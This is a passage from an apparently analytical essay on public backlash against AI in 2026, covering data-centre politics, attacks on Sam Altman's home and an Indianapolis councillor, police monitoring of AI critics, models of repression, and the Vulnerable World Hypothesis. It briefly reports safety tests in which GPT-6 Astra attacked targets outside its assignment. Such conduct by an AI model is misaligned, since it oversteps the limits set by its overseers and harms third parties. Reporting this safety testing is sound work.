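Brown led the Ohio Senate race by 4.9 points. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, so data centres decided the race if they moved about one voter in 40 from Husted to Brown. That is quite possible. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which wanted Husted to win, had warned that data centres were an "anchor" around his neck. But an exit poll that interviews people once can't detect a change of that size.

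Other evidence suggests that the election was mainly about issues other than AI. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, described in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), most people named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to President Trump. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats across 33 states, and as of two days after the election, Republicans hadn't added members in any chamber. Data centres can't easily explain gains in places where nobody planned to build one. These results are hard to reconcile with what Aidan Yao of the investment company Amundi told Reuters, that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

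CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. In the academics' August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that opposition has some effect on voting, but opponents may differ from other people in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they distrust big business. A better test would compare the swing in counties that had a proposed data centre with the swing in similar counties that didn't, much like the studies of robots and the 2016 election.

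### What the winners have promised

The new governors don't take office until January 2027, so they have only made promises so far. Hinojosa wants a moratorium on new data centres and stronger protection for electricity customers. Her plans matter beyond Texas because the state accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due by 2030. She could keep Abbott's pause on permits, but a lasting moratorium would probably need approval from the Legislature, where Democrats won the House and Republicans kept the Senate.

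Acton supports a moratorium and stricter rules in Ohio. In Georgia, Bottoms campaigned on a pause and on making developers more accountable, but local governments may not wait for her. *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail'* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) describes how residents of Coweta County collected signatures in car parks over the summer.

Companies have responded faster. Shortly after the election, the advocacy group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge", in which data-centre companies promise to pay for their own power, use less water and be more open about their plans. Industry lobbyists in Ohio told WVXU that they wanted a state-level policy and hoped to persuade towns to lift their bans (*Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers*, 2026). The pledge is voluntary, and a state law could be used to overrule hostile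 towns. Still, companies are offering concessions they weren't offering when few people objected.

The federal government, by contrast, is pushing companies to build data centres in the United States. Trump said before the election that communities could refuse data centres if they wanted to live in "squalor", and days afterwards he threatened to penalise American companies that build them abroad. A company could therefore face federal pressure to build at home and a ban from the town it chose.

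### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It set fire to an outside gate but injured nobody. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and said he was carrying incendiary devices, kerosene and a document.

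According to the federal complaint, described in KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the document discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman and executives of other AI companies. The complaint alleges that Moreno-Gama told security guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. California prosecutors charged him with offences including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

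He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender said he had been in "a mental health crisis" and had no desire to harm anyone, and she accused prosecutors of overcharging him to please Altman (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and were considering whether she had helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

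ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show there is enough evidence for a trial. The fire and the arrest are well documented, but a court has yet to decide who threw the bottle and whether he meant to kill.

Moreno-Gama had joined the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, about two years earlier. The group told reporters that he had no role in it and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though a moderator had flagged one as ambiguous. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, condemned the attack, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

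### The shooting in Indianapolis

In the same month, somebody fired at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, just before 1 a.m. while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Gibson counted at least 15 rounds, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*, and found a note on the doorstep that read "No Data Centers". The previous week, he had backed a data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood in his district, and a city commission had approved the rezoning it needed.

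Police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted", and the FBI joined the investigation. Police named no suspect and gave no motive in their announcement. The note is therefore the main public evidence of why someone attacked Gibson, and nobody can be sure it was sincere until police identify who left it.

Wu reported in The Washington Post (*Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*) that residents of Martindale-Brightwood had protested peacefully for months, partly because a lead facility had already polluted the neighbourhood. The police statement did not connect the residents to the shooting.

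### Nobody has a good count of attacks

Veilleux-Lepage collected known cases and found fewer than a handful of alleged attackers, but nobody appears to publish a systematic count. Databases of political violence usually record the place, the weapon and the target, so a researcher would have to read each entry to find the ones about AI.

Even then, many cases would be hard to classify. In June 2025, people burned five driverless Waymo taxis in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The taxis run on AI, but the protest was about deportation. Some people accused the company of sharing its camera footage with police, while others probably just wanted to burn something. A count that includes these taxis would make anti-AI violence look much more common than a count of only those attacks whose perpetrators said they opposed AI.

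Threats are more common than attacks and might give earlier warning, but they are even harder to count. Officials don't report every threat to the police, and they may report more after an attack makes the news. A rise in recorded threats after April 2026 could therefore mean that more people made threats or that officials reported more of them.

### Is this instability?

If the allegations and the note are accurate, the two attacks are political violence, which is one form of backlash instability. But they injured nobody and didn't stop the work of OpenAI or the city council, which met the evening after the shooting with Gibson present. The United States has remained stable through much worse attacks. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign against modern technology between 1978 and 1995.

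Public order has not broken down, and the institutions involved are mostly working. A judge checked the Coweta County petition against the state constitution and dismissed one developer's objection. Officials counted the votes, and the losers in Clarksville accepted the result.

Abbott's change of policy comes closest to an abrupt reversal. Under pressure from voters, he went from promoting AI development to stopping permits within about a year, and he still lost. Companies that had planned to build in Texas will now have to wait for Hinojosa's policy and the federal government's response. This is a milder form of the swings Barak describes. It would become instability if governments kept reversing each other's decisions faster than hospitals, power companies and developers could adapt.

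Based on evidence from 2026, opposition to AI in the United States is strong and overwhelmingly lawful, and it has not caused instability on a scale that would threaten the country.

On the optimistic reading, institutions are absorbing the opposition. People who were angry about data centres used petitions, referendums and elections, and often won. Politicians in both parties changed their positions, and companies began to offer better terms. The Luddites had no comparable means of influence. The course of earlier attacks on technology also fits this reading. In 2020, arsonists attacked dozens of British phone masts because of a false theory that 5G spread Covid-19, and the attacks faded while companies continued to build the network.

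On the pessimistic reading, the attacks are an early sign of something worse. Few people have lost their jobs to AI so far, so the largest grievance may be yet to come. Many of the local victories may also disappoint the people who won them, because a ban often can't stop a project that already has permission. Residents who win a vote and then see the project built anyway may conclude that voting is useless. Data-centre bans also don't address the fear of extinction, which prosecutors say motivated Moreno-Gama.

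The optimistic reading explains more of the events of 2026, since it accounts for dozens of votes, while the pessimistic one relies on two attacks and a forecast. But the optimistic reading could quickly prove wrong if job losses rose, and two attacks are too few to show a trend. If attacks happened independently at an average rate of two a year, there would be a 14 percent chance of four or more in the following year, so a doubling would prove little. Six or more would be stronger evidence of a change, since the chance of that would be under 2 percent.

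Threats against local officials would give researchers more cases to study. They could compare places where a petition narrowly qualified for the ballot with places where one narrowly failed. Coweta County's petition qualified by only 94 signatures, so luck played some part in whether its residents got a vote. If threats fell after votes and stayed high where petitions had failed, that would be good evidence that voting reduces anger. If threats rose in places that had voted for a ban and got the data centre anyway, the pessimistic reading would look much stronger. Researchers would need to record threats in the same way everywhere, starting before the votes, and follow the projects long enough to see which ones companies built.

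## How could authoritarian control and backlash increase or restrain each other?

Americans who opposed AI in 2026 could vote against it. Where people have no vote, a ruler facing public anger has to give way or use force. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2005) models this choice as a game between a rich ruling elite and a poorer majority that might revolt. The book predates modern AI, but its model helps separate how AI might make people angrier from how it might make them easier to control.

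### Repression or reform?

Suppose average income is 1. The elite makes up a share δ of the population and receives a share θ of all income, so each member of the elite has θ/δ and each citizen has (1 − θ)/(1 − δ). A revolt always succeeds in the model, but it destroys a share μ of all income. The citizens divide what remains and get (1 − μ)/(1 − δ) each, while the elite gets nothing. Citizens therefore gain from revolt when θ is larger than μ.

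The elite can try to prevent a revolt by promising to tax itself and share the money. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the 1832 Reform Act, citizens have more reason to trust the vote than the promise, because the vote lets them set the tax themselves.

Under democracy, citizens tax all income at a rate τ and pay everyone the same amount, after losing C to waste. A member of the elite pays τθ/δ and gets back τ − C. Repression would instead cost that person a share κ of income, or κθ/δ. The elite prefers repression if it costs less than democracy would. Multiplying both costs by δ/θ gives the condition in the book:

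κ < (1/θ)[δC − τ(δ − θ)]

In a hypothetical country, a revolt would destroy 60 percent of income (μ = 0.6), and the elite is a tenth of the population (δ = 0.1). Democracy would bring a 30 percent tax (τ = 0.3) and waste 5 percent of average income (C = 0.05). If the elite has half of all income, each citizen has 0.56 of average income and would get only 0.44 from a revolt, so nobody revolts. If the elite's share rises to 70 percent, a citizen's income falls to 0.33 and revolt becomes worthwhile.

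Each member of the elite now has an income of 7, which democracy would reduce by about 26 percent, to 5.15. If repression costs 40 percent of elite income, it leaves each member with 4.2, so the elite reforms. If repression costs 10 percent, it leaves 6.3, so the elite represses. Citizens would accept the reform because democracy would give each of them 0.48, slightly more than a revolt would. They would accept a promise alone of the same tax only if they thought the elite was at least 74 percent likely to keep it.

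AI could give people more reason to revolt and also make repression cheaper for the elite. If the owners of AI take more of the national income, θ rises and revolt becomes more attractive. If cameras and software replace police officers, κ falls. It could fall further if the economy no longer needs the people being repressed, because a crackdown would then disrupt less production.

In the example, the cost of repression matters much more than inequality once revolt is worthwhile. Raising the elite's share from 70 to 90 percent moves the threshold for repression only from about 0.26 to 0.27. The example understates the effect of inequality because it holds the tax at 30 percent. In the book, poorer citizens vote for a higher tax when inequality is greater, which gives the elite more to lose from democracy.

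The basic model also assumes that repression always works. A later version gives repression a probability *r* of failing, and if it fails, the citizens revolt and the elite loses everything. In the example with cheap repression, the elite reforms if *r* is above about 18 percent. Much of that risk comes from soldiers who might change sides, as they did in Romania in 1989. An army of obedient machines could therefore make repression more attractive to the elite even if it cost as much as a human army.

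### What the model leaves out

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that people who join a revolt get some private benefit from it, so nobody stays at home and leaves the risk to others. *Game Theoretical Models of Revolution and Democratization* (Yildirim, 2012) discusses another reason people might take part, which is that joining becomes more attractive as more people join. If so, surveillance could prevent a revolt by keeping only the few early participants from finding each other. Yildirim also models protest without revolt and shows that it can lead to democracy under some conditions.

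The basic model assumes that the army makes no decisions of its own and that both sides know how strong the other is. In real life, citizens often have to guess how strong the elite is. In earlier work, Acemoglu and Robinson explored how an elite that offers concessions may look too weak to repress, which can encourage the revolt it wanted to avoid. A government that gives in to opponents of AI might worry about this too, though an elected one has less reason to fear looking weak.

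History only partly supports the theory. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over income distribution in just over half of them. Many of the transitions happened in very unequal countries, where the model predicts that the elite will use repression. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how easier repression changes a ruler's incentives than for predicting which countries will become democracies.

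It also begins with a country that is not a democracy, so it doesn't directly describe the United States. A later chapter applies similar reasoning to coups. If a democracy is very unequal, voters tax the rich heavily, so the rich gain more from overthrowing it. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that very unequal countries may switch back and forth between democracy and dictatorship, as Argentina did for much of the twentieth century. They also describe democracies that avoid a coup by keeping taxes lower than voters want. If AI made a democracy much more unequal, it might still hold elections, but voters might be afraid to vote for the taxes they want in case that provoked a coup.

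### Police monitoring of AI's opponents

Unrest can give a government a reason to watch more people. For example, Chinese police bought more facial recognition technology after protests. Some American police forces have begun to watch opponents of AI. In May 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in WIRED on unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and local fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. The documents refer to "anti-tech violent extremism", a category that neither the FBI nor the department had used in public, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026).

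The authorities fear that disruption will lead to protest, some of it violent. New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that rapid adoption of AI could create a "chaotic atmosphere" in which large protests turn into civil unrest and extremist attacks. The Miami Herald reports that the bureau was looking about five years ahead and was especially worried about big cities. The warning followed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, in which President Trump told agencies to target organised political violence and listed a wide range of "anti-American" beliefs.

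The fear of violence has some basis. Besides the attacks on the homes of Sam Altman and the Indianapolis councillor, *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes how the Vulkangruppe, a German group, set fire to power cables and left thousands of people in Berlin without electricity. In April, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical facilities near Bourges in France. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) mentions an alleged plot to attack a fight at the White House with explosive drones. One suspect had been in contact with a group that complained about data centres' use of water, but the group had other grievances too, so the plot is poor evidence of violence caused by AI.

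Police would be negligent if they ignored such cases, but they go too far when they treat everyone who shares the attackers' opinions as a possible suspect. The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center listed observing or photographing an AI data centre as suspicious activity, though a resident would do both to show a zoning board how close the building is to a school.

Philadelphia police searched social media for posts opposing data centres, according to a police document reported in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026). The First Amendment protects such posts unless they contain something like a genuine threat.

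Even very accurate monitoring would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a region has a million opponents of data centres and ten of them are planning violence. A system that correctly flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others, would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Police would have to investigate more than a thousand harmless people for each dangerous one. AI could make it practical to read a million people's posts, but this problem would remain unless it wrongly flagged far fewer innocent people.

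In 2012, a Senate subcommittee reviewed fusion centres' reports and found that much of the intelligence was poor, most of it had nothing to do with terrorism and some of it put civil liberties at risk. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, told WIRED that suspicious activity reports are often about vague or innocent behaviour and let officers see what they want to see. He fears that police will apply the new category to people who oppose AI lawfully.

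AI companies may gain from closer monitoring. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups have spent months lobbying to let AI companies and federal law enforcement share more information about American citizens. The groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that energy and banking already have. A company whose staff have received death threats has good reason to want warnings from the FBI, but the same arrangement could let the company report people who are only trying to block a construction project.

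Securitisation could also make violence more likely. Lubrano argues that repressing people's concerns adds to their grievances and supports the most radical groups' view of the world. Abrams wants intelligence agencies to look for signs of violent intent without expanding surveillance, because more surveillance could seem to prove opponents of technology right. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI reflect real public concern and don't necessarily lead people to extremism. None of the three measures how often monitoring has radicalised people, so these claims are informed opinion.

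The documents are good evidence that police have watched lawful opponents of AI, but nobody has shown that these reports led to arrests, frightened people away from meetings or relied on AI. Much of the news coverage comes from one journalist, Boguslaw, though Sledge and Biddle's document from Philadelphia supports the general picture.

### Does surveillance provoke protest or prevent it?

Surveillance can provoke protest. Flock, an American company, makes cameras that read number plates. Critics campaign against the cameras as mass surveillance, and a few people have destroyed some. 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* describes fusion-centre bulletins that show police monitoring the campaigners and trying to connect them to the people who break cameras. If this makes the campaigners angrier, surveillance will have created the opposition that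 police then use to justify more surveillance.

The strongest evidence that surveillance can provoke resistance comes from communist Poland. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski, 2022) uses formerly secret records to compare communities with more and fewer secret police officers. Communities with more officers had more protests but less sabotage.

The secret police probably sent officers where they expected trouble, so in this comparison unrest could be the reason for the officers' presence rather than the result of it. Hager and Krakowski therefore used the placement of Catholic priests who were secretly informers. These priests made it easier for the police to watch a community, and the researchers argue that the Church's decisions about where to send priests had nothing to do with how rebellious a place was. The result held when they used this method.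 But an informer might have affected protest in other ways, for example by discouraging his congregation from joining in, and the method can't easily separate such effects from the effect of the police.

Interviews and archives suggested that people protested because they were angry about being watched and wanted to show their neighbours that they were not informers. The protesters avoided sabotage to make it clear that their aims were political. If opponents of AI reacted the same way, surveillance would lead to more demonstrations and less sabotage.

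East Germany suggests the opposite. The Stasi's regional offices recruited informers at different rates, so Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared otherwise similar neighbouring counties on either side of a regional border. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less, took less part in politics and earned less. The Stasi had gone by then, so fear of arrest can't explain the result.

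Both findings may be right. Poles had an independent Church and, from 1980, the trade union Solidarity, which had about ten million members at its height, so an angry person could find others who felt the same way. East Germans had fewer independent organisations, and an informer could make people suspicious even of their friends. If this explanation is right, surveillance is more likely to backfire where people already trust one another and belong to groups the government doesn't control. But it is an explanation after the fact, and two countries are too few to test it.

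AI surveillance may provoke less anger than human surveillance because people notice it less. A Polish family knew when an officer had been asking the neighbours about them, but people don't usually notice a database search. The findings on facial recognition in Chinese cities fit this, since unrest there fell and the researchers saw no general increase in protest. But surveillance that people don't notice also deters them less, so a ruler who wants to frighten them has to reveal some of what he can see, which risks making them angry.

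### Could backlash bring authoritarians to power?

Angry voters might elect a leader who promises to punish AI companies and then weakens the courts or the press. Earlier economic shocks give some reason to worry about this. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced democracies since 1870. They found that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 percent on average after a financial crisis, so a party with 10 percent of the vote would rise to about 13. They found no such effect after ordinary recessions.

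The researchers suggest that voters find financial crises harder to forgive because they blame favouritism and bad policy for them. Voters could see job losses from AI the same way, because the companies involved are famous and have lobbied against regulation, and their own leaders predicted the losses. In a later study, the same researchers found that populist leaders of both left and right tended to weaken judicial independence and press freedom after taking office.

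Voters might not stop such a leader. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates and found that only a small fraction would abandon a candidate they otherwise liked who behaved undemocratically. Abrams reports that in 2025 only 17 percent of Americans trusted the government to do what is right always or most of the time. In another survey, 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. People who trust neither may not object when a politician promises to take power away from both.

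There is some evidence for each part of this argument, but nobody has observed the whole sequence with AI. Extra votes for a far-right party don't necessarily put it in government, and not every populist damages democracy. The robot studies measured support for radical-right parties, but didn't track what those parties went on to do in office.

The first large electoral backlash against AI, in the American elections of 2026, didn't depend on candidates who promised to weaken courts or elections. The best-known winners who campaigned against data centres promised moratoriums and protection for electricity customers, which a governor can pursue through ordinary law. This is only limited evidence that backlash needn't increase authoritarian control, because the winners might behave differently in office and AI hadn't yet caused mass unemployment.

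Support for authoritarian control could also come from people who want to resist the backlash. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account of coups, the rich turn against democracy because voters have too much power over their wealth. The owners of AI might likewise support a president who promised to protect them from heavy taxes, even if he ignored the courts. They wouldn't need many votes of their own if they could pay for his campaign and supply the AI that let him govern without cooperative officials.

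### From job losses to a secret arms race

A government might also respond to fear of AI by taking the best systems out of public view. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak imagines this as one step in a chain of events that begins with job losses and ends in war. The table compares the main steps with events in 2026.

| Step in Barak's scenario | Closest events in 2026 |
|---|---|
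| The public blames AI for large job losses | Partly happened: employers cited AI for many job cuts, but American unemployment was 4 percent in November |
| Opposition slows the building of data centres | Happened in some places: voters approved local bans, and Texas announced a pause on permits |
| Computing power becomes scarce and goes to the richest customers | Backlash was too small to cause this: by one count, local bans had delayed about 6 percent of planned capacity |
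| Terrorists use AI in a serious attack | No clear precedent: the April attackers used a gun and a Molotov cocktail |
| The US government keeps all new models from the public | No precedent: the federal government was encouraging companies to build |
| Only AI companies and security agencies have the best models | Partly happened: Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, but by its own choice |
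| China abandons open models and races in secret | No public sign, though a secret programme would be hard to see |
| One side attacks first | No precedent |

The early steps in Barak's scenario have the clearest precedents, but those precedents don't show that the later steps will follow. The scenario depends most on what the government does after the terrorist attack. Barak expects it to panic and to worry that commercial users are taking computing power it needs. But it could instead require companies to identify and monitor their users. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, expanding surveillance but leaving the public free to use the internet and aeroplanes. A similar response to an AI attack would keep the models available but give the government more information about everyone who used them.

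Barak worries that backlash will stop useful AI while military AI continues. Something similar happened with nuclear technology in Germany, which closed its last three nuclear power stations in April 2023 after decades of protest. The protesters had also opposed the American nuclear bombs kept in the country, but those remained. The power stations were easier to close because the government could do so by ordinary law, while removing the bombs would have upset its allies.

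If AI moved into secret projects, authoritarian misuse would become easier even without a war. A few officials and executives would have systems that nobody else could use or examine, and Forethought lists this kind of exclusive access as a risk factor for coups. Courts and journalists would have worse AI than the people they are supposed to check. The public might also become more afraid of AI it couldn't see, and demand restrictions that the secret projects could ignore.

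Barak compares the final race to the one for the hydrogen bomb, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each feared what the other was building. That race was dangerous, but neither side attacked. Both could retaliate, and each could see roughly what the other had tested. Barak's ending is therefore more likely if AI gives one side an advantage large enough to prevent retaliation, and if the other side can't tell how long that advantage will last.

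He also thinks public opposition to AI could slow American progress relative to China, where the public is much more positive about it. He proposes giving people real benefits and dealing with job losses, since he doubts a publicity campaign would help. This would be better than secrecy, because people can judge and complain about AI they use themselves.

### Can lawful opposition act as a check?

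Lawful backlash can reduce the risk of authoritarian misuse if it changes what governments and companies are allowed to do with AI. Backlash has led to limits on surveillance in the United States before. From 1956 to 1971, the FBI's COINTELPRO programme spied on and harassed civil rights leaders, opponents of the Vietnam War and others, often on the grounds that they might become violent. After the press and a Senate committee exposed it, the Justice Department issued guidelines in 1976 that limited when the FBI could investigate political groups. Two years later, Congress created a special court to approve surveillance for foreign intelligence.

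After the September 11 attacks, the Justice Department loosened some of these limits. Its 2002 guidelines again let agents attend public political meetings without evidence of a crime. The limits were written when people feared the government, and they weakened when people came to fear terrorists more. An AI attack could lead the government to loosen such limits again.

Opposition to facial recognition has had similar results. In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using it, and several others followed. After the 2020 protests over the police murder of George Floyd, Amazon stopped selling its system to police, at first for a year. But New Orleans partly reversed its ban in 2022 after crime rose, and The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The bans made the technology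 harder to use, but police could sometimes get around them.

Workers can also refuse to build a system. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Losing one supplier caused the government trouble but didn't change its legal powers, as in the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

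The backlash of 2026 is larger than any of these movements, though most of it has a different target. A data-centre ban protects residents from noise and higher electricity bills, but police can still search a face database hosted in another state. In the August survey, few respondents gave general distrust of AI as a reason for their views on data centres. A company could satisfy many of the other respondents by paying for its own power, and still sell surveillance software to the government.

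Some politicians have responded more broadly. By June 2026, Abrams counted 14 states considering pauses on data centres while they studied the effects, and also pointed to a new executive order and a bipartisan House bill. She thinks state moratoriums might ease some of the pressure behind anti-technology violence. This is plausible for people angry about a data centre in their town, but nobody has yet shown that moratoriums reduce threats or attacks.

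Acemoglu and Robinson's distinction between concessions and reform helps show which victories are likely to last. A six-month moratorium is a concession, because officials can let it expire once people lose interest. A reform, such as a law requiring voters to approve every large data centre, gives people power they can still use after the protest ends. A similar reform for surveillance would require agencies to get a warrant before searching purchased location data, and let people sue agencies that don't. Public anger could help pass such a law, but opponents of AI would first have to ask for it.

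## Do safeguards against one risk make the other worse?

A warrant requirement for location data would limit a government without giving anyone a dangerous tool. Many other safeguards involve a harder choice, because keeping powerful AI away from terrorists can also keep it away from the journalists and judges who check a government.

Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes this as a conflict between control and distribution. Control, which means letting fewer people use, study or build the strongest AI, helps prevent attacks by individuals and small groups. Distribution, which means letting more people do so, makes it harder for a ruler or a company to have far better AI than everyone else. Barak thinks neither extreme would work. He accepts restrictions that address specific, measurable dangers, but distrusts measures that reduce competition between developers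 or reserve advanced AI for a select group.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how governments reasonably worried about bioterrorism and disinformation might introduce intense surveillance and let only a trusted minority use AI, which could entrench a totalitarian regime. Public backlash could push a government toward more control if people fear an attack, or toward wider access if they resent a few rich companies.

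### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

The best-known argument for control is in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", where the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

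This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. If one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter them. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk to civilisation by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to destroy it. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of attackers would prevent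 the destruction only about 5 percent of the time.

Governments would therefore have to stop nearly every attack before it happened. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1 percent of world economic output. He also thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

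Bostrom offers no overall judgement on whether anyone should build such a surveillance system, and he warns that it could protect despots from rebellion. But he doubts that governments can safely wait for clear evidence of a black ball, because the system would take years to build and the warning might be short.

### Objections to Bostrom

Surveillance of individuals doesn't restrain the government that carries it out. Bostrom accepts that it would do little about states with an incentive to strike first, and could even make them more dangerous. He therefore adds strong global governance, which in theory could come from one superpower imposing its will on the others. But these protections could help to bring about another catastrophe, an autocracy that lasts indefinitely, because a dominant power that could watch everyone would have much of what *AGI and Lock-in* says such a regime needs.

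Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that universal surveillance requires a hegemon, which the world may not have. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he prefers to "armor the sheep", meaning to protect potential victims rather than hunt down every attacker. His essay *d/acc* (2025) calls for faster, decentralised and democratic development of technologies that improve defence. Barak's examples include detecting new viruses early, producing vaccines quickly and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The first two would also help against natural pandemics, and none requires watching the whole population. Bostrom also wants protective technology to come first, but points out that this doesn't solve the problem if attack stays much easier than defence.

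Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to treating risks as security threats. A threat is usually direct and imminent, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain. If the mere possibility of disaster justifies emergency powers, those powers may never end, because another disaster is always possible. Whoever claims to protect "humanity" also gets to decide whose interests count as humanity's.

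Repression could even create the people Bostrom fears. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by Ćirković, points out that this "apocalyptic residual" isn't a fixed group. Ćirković names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and the Polish study of secret police found that surveillance increased protest but reduced sabotage. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers could avoid the dangerous ones. Bostrom might reply that attackers could use the same map to find dangerous technologies.

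There may also be no black ball. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, treats this as an open question and calls the optimistic alternative the "Friendly World Hypothesis". He also sketches a form of surveillance that would be provably beneficial.

These objections are stronger in some fields than in others. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes software flaws easy to find and fix. He is less sure about biological weapons. Tighter control is therefore easier to justify for AI that can design a pathogen than for AI in general.

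### Restricted access to strong models

A developer can give a model's full capabilities to vetted users and give everyone else a version that refuses dangerous requests. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

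OpenAI had good reason to be careful. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in simulations with its cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

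Restricting such a model probably makes a serious attack, and therefore the panic in Barak's scenario, less likely. But it also creates the exclusive access that Forethought lists as a risk factor for coups. Barak argues that national security and AI research are the riskiest uses, so a model safe enough for them should be safe enough to share if its use is monitored. He also thinks monitoring deters misuse better than refusal does. A North Korean intelligence officer has little to lose if a model refuses to help, but might not try at all if he expects the attempt to expose his operation.

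A company that monitors every user to catch hackers could also use that monitoring to find dissidents. Barak would let only AI monitors see the data, with clear rules about what they may report and strict limits on how long anyone keeps it. Users would need a way to check that the company followed those rules. Restricted access is easier to defend if it is temporary, and OpenAI says it plans to widen access to Astra's cyber capabilities through its Daybreak programme.

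### State-run AI projects

A government could build the strongest AI itself or merge private companies into one national project. This would reduce the risk that a company executive seizes power, and a single project might be easier to protect from spies. But it would also put the best AI under a head of state who already commands the army. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that merging the projects would be a bad idea, largely because it would concentrate power.

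The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how little oversight such a project can have. Congress paid for it, but few members knew what it was. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Congress created a civilian commission and its own oversight committee in 1946, after the United States had used the bomb. If an AI project gave its leaders a decisive advantage, oversight that began afterwards might come too late.

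A public project doesn't have to be secret. In September 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model with public weights and documented training data. This openness might reassure people who distrust AI companies. But Apertus was much weaker than the leading models, so it doesn't show that a government would publish a system with real military value.

### Open weights

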